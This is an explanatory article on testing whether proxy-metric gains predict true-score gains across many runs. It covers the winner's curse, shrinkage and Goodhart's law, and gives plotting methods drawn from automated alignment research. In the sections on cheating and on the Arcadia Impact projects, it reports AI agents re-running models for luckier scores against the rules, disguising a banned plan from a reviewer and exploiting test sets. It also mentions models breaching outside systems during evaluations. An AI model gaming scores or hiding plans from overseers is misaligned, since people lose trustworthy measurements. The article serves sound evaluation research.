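# Does Improvement on a Proxy Metric Predict Improvement on the True Score? How to Check Across Many Runs

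## What are a proxy metric and a true score, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A proxy metric is a measurement that people use in place of one that matters more but is harder to obtain. Medical researchers count AIDS patients' CD4 white blood cells as a stand-in for deaths. Subscription companies track how much members use the product this week, because cancellations come slowly. AI developers score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with automatic marking), because they cannot watch every conversation a model will have. In each of these fields, people then work to improve the proxy, hoping that the measurement it replaces will improve too.

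### A team that wants fewer deceptions

Suppose a team wants a language model to deceive people less often in open conversation. Waiting for users to catch the model lying would take too long, so the team scores it on deception benchmarks and looks for training methods that raise the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a project of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with AI agents as the researchers. The agents proposed ways to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, so that it would less often state something it "knows" to be false when a user pressures it. Training with each method took about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scored the result, and the agents read the scores before their next attempt.

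The proxy metric here came from three parts of a benchmark called MASK, and the baseline was the model before any of this training. For each part, Chen and colleagues measured the gain over the baseline as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

A model that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the three fractions, which is the cube root of their product. A method that leaves any part at or below the baseline therefore scores zero overall.

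Every trained model produced by such a search is a candidate, and the candidate with the highest proxy score is the winner. A run is one execution of the whole search. In this project, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours in each run and produced roughly 150 scored candidates. In other projects, a run may produce only one candidate, as when a laboratory trains a single model.

The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool, for the true score. In Petri, one AI model invents a new scenario and talks with the model under test over one or more turns. A judge model then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Nobody used Petri scores to choose a method. The project also had a held-out benchmark, DeceptionBench, which the agents never saw. The researchers used it to pick one of the leading methods, so it was also a proxy metric for that final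 choice.

According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the agents closed 85% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Under audit, the selected method scored 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The best possible grade is 1, so the method closed a little over a quarter of the gap on that scale. The smaller fraction is not in itself a sign of failure, because the two scales measure different things, but it shows why a gain on one cannot be taken as a gain on the other. Sometimes little or nothing carries over. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model reads), and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

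### Why people measure the true score so rarely

The simplest reason is the number of audits required. Chen and colleagues ran 100 audits for each method when they looked at several methods on the same leaderboard. At that rate, auditing all 150 or so candidates for one type of failure would take about 15,000 conversations, each of which would have to be graded.

In other fields, the true score may be a long-term outcome that moves slowly, varies a lot by chance and can be too expensive to measure. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in A/B tests, in which a company shows a changed product to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. People who run such tests call the true score the "north star" metric, while medical researchers call the proxy a "surrogate".

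A true score can also be available every time and still provide little information. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, points out that a subscription service can see which members have stayed by the end of an experiment, but most product changes affect retention so slightly that only a very large experiment can detect the effect. Chou proposes basing decisions on a weighted average of the proxy and the north star (the true score). The north star gets more weight as the experiment grows, and the proxy gets more weight the better it tracks the north star. A sensitive proxy can't simply replace the north star, however. In *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), the metrics that responded fastest tended to detect fewer of the north star's long-term movements.

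The remaining reason is that a measurement can check an optimisation process only if it isn't used in that process. This would hold even if the true score were cheap, quick and precise. Once a team trains against a measurement or uses it to pick winners, it becomes another proxy metric. Chen and colleagues used Petri as the independent test in their main experiments, but in a later one they set an agent to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly on its Petri results. Petri was the proxy in that experiment, and checking it would have required another measurement.

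Most true scores are themselves stand-ins. An audit with an invented user is closer to real conversation than a benchmark question is, but it is still a test, and Chen and colleagues call all their evaluations "only proxies for deployment misalignment". After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". CD4 counts stand in for survival, and a member's renewal for the long-run health of a business. "True score" therefore means whichever measurement comes closest to what people care about and is not used in the optimisation.

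### Four questions that look like one

When someone asks whether a proxy metric predicts the true score, they may have any of these in mind:

- Does the winner do better than the baseline on the true score?
- Across the candidates, do larger gains on the proxy go with larger gains on the true score?
- Among candidates that are already good, does choosing by the proxy choose well?
- Would it help to push the proxy further than anyone has pushed it so far?

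A yes to the question about the winner doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. In an invented example, the untrained model deceives in 40 of 100 audited conversations, and a team has six candidates.

| Candidate | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Deceptions in 100 conversations | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 40 | – |
| A | 10% | 28 | 12 |
| B | 20% | 22 | 18 |
| C | 30% | 32 | 8 |
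| D | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| E | 50% | 24 | 16 |
| F | 60% | 30 | 10 |

The team reports candidate F, which scored highest on the benchmarks, and correctly says that deceptions fell from 40 to 30. Yet across the six candidates, the correlation between proxy gain and true gain is exactly zero, so a larger proxy gain does not predict a larger true gain. Among the three candidates with the highest benchmark scores, the order is reversed in the audit, with D best and F worst. Choosing at random from all six would have reduced deceptions by between 14 and 15 on average, compared with 10 for F. If the team then trained F for longer, until it closed 75% of the benchmark gap, and a new audit found 36 deceptions, the extra training on the proxy would have made F worse, though still better than the baseline of 40.

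The figures could come out this way if all six methods share one useful ingredient, such as training examples in which the model's response is "I don't know". That ingredient might account for the whole improvement over the baseline, while the differences in benchmark score could come from how well each method happens to suit the format of the benchmark's questions.

The deception project has a milder version of the same gap. Chen and colleagues audited the selected method, which scored 5.7, and one from the middle of the leaderboard, which scored 5.4. The lower score is slightly safer, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training at all, so the benchmarks did separate bad methods from decent ones. The selected method did beat the baseline, but that is not evidence that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top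 improved safety.

A proxy can also track the true score well until someone optimises it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this possibility. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that a base policy produces (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The proxy is "hackable" if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximised average speed did worse on the true reward than the human drivers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same threshold, so both papers count a result as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below the base policy's. This standard is demanding enough to exclude Candidate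 F after its extra training, even though its true score had fallen.

### Correlation and slope

People usually use one of two numbers, the correlation or the regression slope, to describe whether larger proxy gains come with larger true gains. Both describe a chart in which each candidate is a point, with its proxy gain on the horizontal axis and its true gain on the vertical axis. The correlation measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. It has no units and ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The regression slope is the slope of the line that best fits the points, and it measures how much the true gain rises, on average, for each extra unit of proxy gain.

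The correlation can be high even when the slope is too small to matter. Suppose each additional ten points of benchmark gap closed meant exactly one fewer deception per 100 conversations. The correlation would be 1, but going from candidate A to candidate F would prevent only five deceptions per 100 conversations. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the true gains and divided by the standard deviation of the proxy gains. Neither the correlation nor the slope shows whether the winner improves on the untrained model. Both would stay the same if every candidate's true gain were lower by the same amount, even if that made all the candidates worse than the untrained model.

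Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between an experiment's measured effect on the proxy, noise included, and its true effect on the long-term outcome. They use the noisy measurement because that is what a company has when it makes a decision. Estimating this correlation requires many experiments, and they used 307 past A/B tests of an industrial recommendation system.

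### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the starting point of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Neither version includes a reason for the collapse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which bear on the four questions in different ways.

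Selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart, occurs because anyone who picks the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also picks the largest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone: height helps, but the tallest player available is unlikely to be the best. Selection on noise also causes the winner's curse, in which the top candidate's score tends to overstate its quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is mild, and a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average. But if very large errors are common enough, the relationship among the top scorers can turn negative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows this for errors with a heavier tail than the goal.

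In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the true score no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track storm damage in the usual way. A correlation measured in ordinary weather would not show this. The same mechanism can produce over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true score falls.

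Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal normally move together, but someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of a chatbot's answers. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, may then score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by those scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

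Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party who has their own aims and responds to the metric. In the standard story, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it. The deception project was part of a larger study of ten alignment failures, in which Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating by the agents. In 26 of the 39, the agent had trained and submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which is deliberate selection on noise. One of those re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard.

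## Why does the best run say so little?

When a search ends, people usually measure the winner's true score and compare it with the baseline. A good result is useful, especially if only the winner will be used. But it can't show whether candidates with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true scores, because that requires true scores from several candidates. The winner's proxy score is also likely to be too high because of the winner's curse.

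### One candidate has no slope

Suppose three teams each train a language model to deceive people less. Each team's winner closes 60% of the gap on the benchmarks and deceives in 30 of 100 audited conversations, down from 40 for the untrained model. The teams' other candidates are quite different. In this invented example, the columns give the number of deceptions in 100 conversations.

| Gap closed on the benchmarks | Team A | Team B | Team C |
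|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 37 | 30 | 22 |
| 40% | 33 | 30 | 26 |
| 60% (winner) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Team A has good reason to keep raising the benchmark score. Team B got the whole benefit from its weakest method and could have stopped there. Team C should discard its winner and use the candidate that closed only 20% of the gap. But if the teams audit only the baseline and the winner, all three get the same two numbers, 40 and 30.

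Those two numbers give a line that falls by ten deceptions over 60 points of benchmark gap. The line describes the candidates in between fairly well for Team A, but not for Teams B and C, because the step from no training to some training had a different effect from the steps after it. A comparison with the baseline combines both effects.

Testing the winners of more searches doesn't show how the middle-ranked methods would do either. Chen and colleagues ran separate searches for ten alignment failures, and in all ten the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. That would happen only about once in a thousand tries if each winner had been as likely to do worse as better, so it is good evidence that the winners beat their baselines. But each winner came from its own leaderboard, with its own benchmarks, and the ten results don't show how any winner compared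 with the methods ranked below it.

### A study that tested its top methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak teacher model trains a stronger student model. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The proxy metric was "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which works like the closed fraction in the deception project, with the weak teacher's score as the baseline. A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

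Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The experiment used small models, a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.5 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat answers was better.

Anthropic then tested the two highest-scoring methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy use of the untrained student's own guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths.

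The method that did better on chat therefore also did better on both new tasks. This is a little encouraging, but with only two methods, the correlation between their scores on any two tasks has to be exactly 1 or −1 unless they tie on one of the tasks, however weak the real relationship is. Both methods also came from the top of the leaderboard, so the results do not show whether a method with a PGR of 0.4 would have done worse in maths or just as well.

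The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement. According to Wen and colleagues, the best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and give its PGR as 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the production test did not include the best-performing method.

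### Why the winning score is too high

The inflation of the winner's score is easiest to derive from a simple model:

measured proxy = quality + noise

Quality here means the average score a candidate would get if the team measured it infinitely many times. Noise is the difference between that average and the score it actually got. Noise comes from the particular questions on the test, randomness in the model's answers and inconsistent grading.

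Suppose 150 candidates are equally good, and their scores differ only because of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will, on average, be about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look much better than the average candidate even though it is equally good.

Picking the best run can inflate its score by many points. If a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 such models each took their own test of 200 questions, the winner would score about 59% instead of 50%. The inflation is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, as they usually do, because an unusually easy set raises every score together and only noise that differs between models affects which one wins.

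The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The highest of 10 draws averages 1.54, the highest of 50 averages 2.25, and the highest of 1,000 averages only 3.24. Reports on automated research often include a chart of the best score so far. That line will climb even if the agents never find anything better than their first attempt, because it rises with every lucky score and never falls.

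Real candidates do differ in quality. Suppose that quality also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the noise. The variances add up to 2, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winner's measured score is now about 2.65 × 1.41 = 3.75 above the average. Since quality and noise vary by the same amount, the best guess is that half of this lead, about 1.87, comes from quality and the other half from luck.

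The search was still useful. The best of the 150 candidates would have a true quality about 2.65 above average, and choosing by the noisy score gets the team about 70% of that gain. Reporting a gain of 3.75 would overstate the improvement.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the random seed. If the team releases the trained model, a lucky seed counts as quality because the model keeps any real advantage the seed gave it. If the team wants a method to apply to a larger model, that luck counts as noise because the team will have to train again and can't expect to be as lucky.

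Smith and Winkler named this effect in the study of business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that even when every estimate is right on average, the option that looks best will, on average, fall short of its estimate. With three options of equal value and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reported that a simulation error had made this decline look too fast. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

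Companies face the same problem when they use the same A/B tests to choose product changes and to estimate how much those changes help. Mudd and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual confidence intervals are then invalid too, and that the bias is largest when the noise is large and the true effect is small.

### How much to discount the winner

The even split between quality and luck is a special case of a general formula, often called shrinkage because it pulls each score back towards the average:

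expected quality = average + reliability × (measured score − average)

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose the scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated scores of the same model have a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the scores is 25, of which 9 comes from noise and 16 from differences in quality, so the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. If the winner scored 13 points above the average, its expected quality is 0.64 × 13, or about 8 points above the average.

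Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. If they breed only from the animals with the highest milk yields, the next generation exceeds the average by a fraction of the parents' advantage. Their equation uses heritability in place of reliability.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, but it still tends to deduct more after a larger search, because the winning score is usually higher and the formula deducts the same fraction of any score. The formula works only if quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the noise averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, and the team knows the average and both variances. If an agent submits one model ten times and keeps the best score, the noise in that score averages above zero, and the formula deducts too little. Top scores also need a larger deduction when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning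 that it is occasionally enormous.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The program scored them on a small set of test items and, in the simplest setup, kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 items when the loop used 16 items for selection, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

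When Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewrites using 16 items, only between 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage over the average rewrite remained on other items. In one set of runs of this size, winners' raw advantages were too large by 5 points on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. But a single run gives only a rough estimate of the reliability, and the bell-curve version of the formula sometimes gave too high a value. Some of the rewrites were disastrous, and a few very bad candidates increase the variance of quality, which raises the calculated reliability without making it easier to tell the good candidates apart.

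A loop of this kind can show steady progress while the true score falls. If a proposed change is harmful by one standard deviation of the noise, it will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and the loop will accept it. These accepted changes have an average measured gain of about half a standard deviation, so the log contains only improvements even though each change did harm. Harmful proposals were common in practice. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's fully measured runs were better than the instruction they would replace.

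Shrinkage makes the winner's score more realistic, but it doesn't help choose a better winner. If the noise is the same for every run, the formula pulls all the scores toward the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, found that correcting the scores reduced the inflation but that models with nearly equal ability were still hard to rank.

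### What a fresh measurement fixes

A team can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the winner again on new test items. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, and the new score is as likely to be too high as too low. In the example with equal variation in quality and noise, the winner scored 3.75 the first time and would average 1.87 the second time.

A single new measurement can still be quite inaccurate. Hu and Tang compared the starting instruction with the final one on 64 fresh items. This removed the average bias, but a typical single estimate was still wrong by about 6 points. The team also has to choose its winner before taking the new measurement. If it measures the top five candidates again and reports whichever now scores highest, it introduces the same bias again by selecting the best of those five scores.

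A prediction can't replace the new measurement. In some fields, researchers choose a policy, such as a rule for assigning treatments, because a statistical model predicts that it will work well. They may then evaluate the policy with a second model, fitted to data they had set aside. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that this safeguard does not rule out false gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

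The true score of a winner is usually a fresh measurement, because nobody used it to choose the winner. In the deception project from the previous section, selection can inflate the winner's benchmark score, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about the best of roughly 150 scored methods, but the audit score does not have that bias. Even if the true score measured exactly the same quality as the proxy, and the only flaw in either was random noise, a winner with a proxy gain of 3.75 would show a true gain of 1.87 on average. Losing half the gain under audit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the candidate exploited the benchmark.

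But measuring the winner again doesn't solve the three teams' problem. If Team C audited its winner a thousand times, it would know very precisely that the model deceives in 30 of 100 conversations, and it still wouldn't know that a lower-ranked candidate deceives in only 22.

### Agents that re-run for luck

The luck in the examples so far has been accidental, but an agent that can see its scores can also exploit luck deliberately. If the agent submits the same model ten times and the leaderboard keeps the best result, its expected score rises by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise.

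Re-runs of this kind made up most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed. They broke a rule, because the monitor's instructions listed reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs as cheating. One agent called the situation "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was rational. Other agents copied the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a banned plan from the reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

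In the weak-to-strong project, agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the best-scoring one, used it to train the next set and repeated the process. They accept that their test set had in effect become part of the search, so the winning PGR of 0.97 may include some luck. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scoring. Averaging repeated scores of the same model, instead of keeping the highest, would remove most of the reward for re-running it.

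The alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three of its own projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each one, four to six Claude agents worked towards a score and posted their results to a shared leaderboard. A typical run produced a couple of hundred submissions. The team also questioned agents about their goals in a copy of the conversation, so that the work could continue.

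In one project, agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the interviews showed that one agent had decided most of the differences among its best results were noise, and had then made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It explained that only its highest score would count, and that it would have stopped much earlier without a competition.

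In another project, agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and language models scored it. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, and began resubmitting identical drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and supplied their own draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a second attempt with a different Claude model. The team suspects that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged the behaviour.

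The third project had the best outcome, but its leaderboard was almost useless for picking the best run. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. Their early methods already got the maximum score, so the top runs were tied and the score could not separate good methods from better ones. The agents then built harder tests and eventually found a method that worked.

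### A striking failure is also one candidate

Even a good proxy metric can fail dramatically in some cases, so one such failure doesn't prove that the metric is bad. People notice these failures because they are dramatic, which is also a form of selection. Take 150 candidates again, and suppose that the proxy and the true score both measure the same quality, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Any difference between a candidate's two scores then comes only from noise. Even so, in the worst of the 150 cases, the true score would fall short of the proxy by about 3.75 on average.

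The test on Claude Sonnet 4 is a single case, though it was not a deliberate search for a bad example. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said in its headline that the results had "vanished in production". That fairly describes one method, but showing that PGR on small models fails to predict gains on large ones would require testing several methods with different PGRs on the large model. The failure may also have had a cause specific to this test. The method depended on the production model's own preferences between answers, and Wen and colleagues tried to elicit them in only one way, by making the model choose A or B in a single token. The preferences they got were too weak to correct the training labels.

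Arcadia Impact's second attempt at the blog post shows that a bad impression can hide useful work. The researcher had dismissed the whole run because of the resubmissions. The interviews later revealed that one agent had restarted without its earlier conversation, stopped copying its rivals' entries and begun collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It went back to chasing the score after it lost first place.

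## How do you plot proxy scores against true scores over many runs?

To see whether higher proxy scores go with higher true scores, a team needs both scores for candidates that did badly, moderately and well. Plotting them takes minutes. Most of the work lies in deciding what to measure and in keeping the true score out of the search. A team could proceed like this:

1. Before the search, write down which measurement will serve as the true score and how often to repeat it for each candidate.
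2. During the search, log every candidate and its proxy score, including candidates that crash or break a rule.
3. Afterwards, measure the true score of every candidate. If that costs too much, take a sample from across the whole range of proxy scores, with extra candidates from the top.
4. Measure the proxy again on new test items, for the same candidates and for the baseline.
5. Subtract the baseline from both scores. Plot the proxy gain horizontally and the true gain vertically, with error bars in both directions.
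6. Join candidates that came from the same run, and mark the winner and any disqualified candidates.

### Fix the true score and keep it out of the search

Writing down the choice of true score before seeing the results keeps a team from unintentionally picking whichever audit agrees with the benchmarks. The same note can record what the team expects to find. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compared Claude and Codex on recordings of Quran recitation, fixed three hypotheses before the runs, including that Codex's score would drop much further than Claude's on unseen recordings. The experimenters also split the recordings once, into 151 for the search and 107 for the test, and themselves scored the final solutions on the test recordings. In an earlier round, the failure reports had shown the agents the expected answers.

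A registered plan can change as long as the changes stay visible. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested whether an AI agent writes better algorithms for finding patterns in DNA when it has to follow the steps of the scientific method. Smith registered the plan before the first run and later added twelve dated amendments without editing the original text. Smith had assumed in the plan that removing steps could not help. This turned out to be wrong, and the dates show that the opposite finding came after the plan was written.

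A true score can also lose its independence gradually, as people look at it and adjust their choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables who wanted to predict a yes-or-no label. The variables and the label were random, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set. She kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and passed a threshold in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, which was no longer a fair test because she had used it to rule out variables.

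An alignment team could do the same with its audits if it audits a few methods, drops the kind that does badly, then searches and audits again. After several rounds, the remaining methods are partly those that happen to suit the audit, which has become a second proxy metric. Organisers of machine learning competitions often see this effect when they have a second test set that they use only once, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

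Using a new set of audits for each round avoids the problem, but dividing a fixed dataset among ten rounds leaves each with a tenth of the data. Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less data by limiting what the analyst learns from each check. If the training and holdout results agree, their program confirms only that they agree. If they differ, it returns a number with noise deliberately added. Plain yes-or-no answers also limit how closely anyone can tailor a method to the holdout data, because ten of them can come out in only 1,024 ways. Repeated use of the holdout data doesn't always do much damage, however. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between reported and true performance, which could in principle be large, stays small in ordinary machine learning research.

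The team can still collect true scores during the search, as long as nothing in the search depends on them. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents that does this. The system uses one set of data to guide the search, a second, hidden set to make the final choice, and a third as the test. It scores candidates on all three, but neither the agents nor the program that coordinates them receives the test scores. The team can then plot every candidate, and the test scores have no effect on which candidates appear in the chart.

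### Log everything, then spread the sample

Disqualified candidates often have the highest proxy scores. When Chen and colleagues had agents train a 32-billion-parameter model directly against Petri audits, the best permitted submission scored 21.61. The highest score was 48.02, but the rules excluded that model because it refused too many harmless requests. Every submission between the two failed the same check. Without those points on the chart, readers would think the search never got beyond 21.61, and they wouldn't see that choosing by audit score alone would have selected the over-cautious model. Chen and colleagues drew rejected submissions as crosses, in bold if they scored higher than the winner.

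The plot should also include candidates with no true score. One of Smith's charts omits a program with a proxy score of about 1.02 because it returned no results on real data. Smith discloses this in the caption, but a candidate like this is strong evidence against the proxy at the top of its range, and omitting it makes the proxy look better. A separate symbol along the bottom edge would show it.

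Some exclusions are justified. Two of Smith's runs submitted exact copies of an earlier winner after reading the study's own leaderboard, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from the affected period. Such a rule is safe because it depends on when the runs took place, not how they scored.

If the team can't audit every method, it has to choose a sample. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that had passed the capability checks and scored above zero, then audited those at the 1st, 10th, 50th and 100th percentiles. They acknowledge that four methods are too few to show whether the relationship levels off or keeps rising slowly. Requiring a score above zero also excluded any method that improved on two benchmarks but failed on the third.

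Percentiles have another drawback when a search converges, because most candidates then have similar scores and the low end gets few points. Dividing the range of scores into bands of equal width avoids this. From 150 candidates, a team might take the top ten, split the scores of the rest into five bands and draw four from each, at random so that nobody can pick the ones that look interesting. At 100 conversations per candidate, these 30 audits would need 3,000 conversations, compared with 15,000 for auditing every candidate. The low-scoring candidates are needed to see a trend, and the extra ones at the top cover the region from which the team will choose.

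The same 3,000 conversations could instead cover all 150 candidates at 20 each. In the deception project, 100 audits gave a 95% interval of about ±0.6 on the ten-point scale, so 20 audits would give about ±1.4. Covering more candidates is better for seeing the general trend, despite the wider error bars, but deciding whether the winner really does worse than a particular rival is easier with fewer candidates and narrower bars.

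### Measure again and draw the chart

The team already has a proxy score for every candidate, but the highest scores are inflated because luck helped put them at the top (the winner's curse). On a chart with proxy scores on the horizontal axis, this places the top candidates too far to the right, so the trend seems to flatten there even if the proxy is sound. Scoring the candidates again on fresh test items removes this distortion.

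Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that when a team picks a winner by the average of several stored scores per candidate, no formula based on those scores alone can give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality in every case. Scoring the winner once more does give an unbiased estimate. With three stored scores, the team could instead choose by two and evaluate with the third, then rotate which score it holds back. This gives an unbiased estimate for choosing by two scores, but choosing by all three may lead to a different winner.

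The original proxy scores are still useful because they determined which candidate won. The winner's marker belongs on that candidate even if another scores higher on the new items.

Both axes should run so that higher is better. For Petri grades, where lower is safer, the vertical axis therefore shows the drop in grade from the baseline. The baseline is itself a measurement, so its error affects every gain:

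error of the gain = √(candidate's error² + baseline's error²)

Chen and colleagues combine each candidate's error with the baseline's error in this way. The resulting error bars are right for comparing a candidate with the baseline, but too wide for comparing two candidates, because an error in the baseline moves every point up or down by the same amount. A clearer chart gives each point only its own error bars and shows the baseline's uncertainty as a band around zero. Measuring the baseline several times as often as any one candidate keeps that band narrow.

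The two axes don't need the same units. If you instead subtract one score from the other and plot only the gap, the gap changes whenever the proxy's units or starting point change, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. *FML-bench* (2026) can subtract because it puts improvements on its validation and test data on the same normalised scale, but its unsigned version of the gap doesn't show which improvement was larger.

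Connecting the candidates from each run with a line shows which points belong together. Ten versions of one method are weaker evidence than ten unrelated methods, but they look the same without the lines. The lines can also reveal a decline within a run that is hard to see when all the points are plotted together. Smith measured 256 programs sampled at set stages of their runs. In one run, the true score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the agent kept improving the proxy.

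### A ten-run example

Suppose a team does ten separate runs, each producing one candidate. The team measures every gain from the same baseline and sorts the runs by proxy gain. The numbers are invented, and both scales are in arbitrary units.

| Proxy gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

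All ten points lie above the zero line, so every run beat the baseline. True gain rises with proxy gain, apart from one small dip, until it reaches 10 at a proxy gain of 7, then falls to 8, 7 and 4. The last point is the winner, and six of the other nine runs have higher true gains. Comparing only the winner with the baseline would correctly show a gain of 4, but a run picked at random would have gained 5.5 on average.

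The height of the points above zero shows whether the candidates are better than the baseline. The trend from left to right shows how well the proxy ranks them. In this example, the points rise overall, and the correlation is positive. The right half of the chart shows how the proxy performs among the candidates that a team might use. Here, the proxy ranks the four runs with the highest proxy gains in exactly the reverse order of their true gains.

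The error bars determine how seriously to take that. With bars of ±1 on the true gains, the drop from 10 to 4 is clear. With bars of ±4, a flat line at about 7 would pass through all four of the last bars, and the team couldn't tell whether the true score falls at the highest proxy gains or just stops rising. The steepness of the decline also depends on one point, the winner. Without it, the chart would still show a decline after a proxy gain of 7, but a much gentler one.

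### The best-of-n curve

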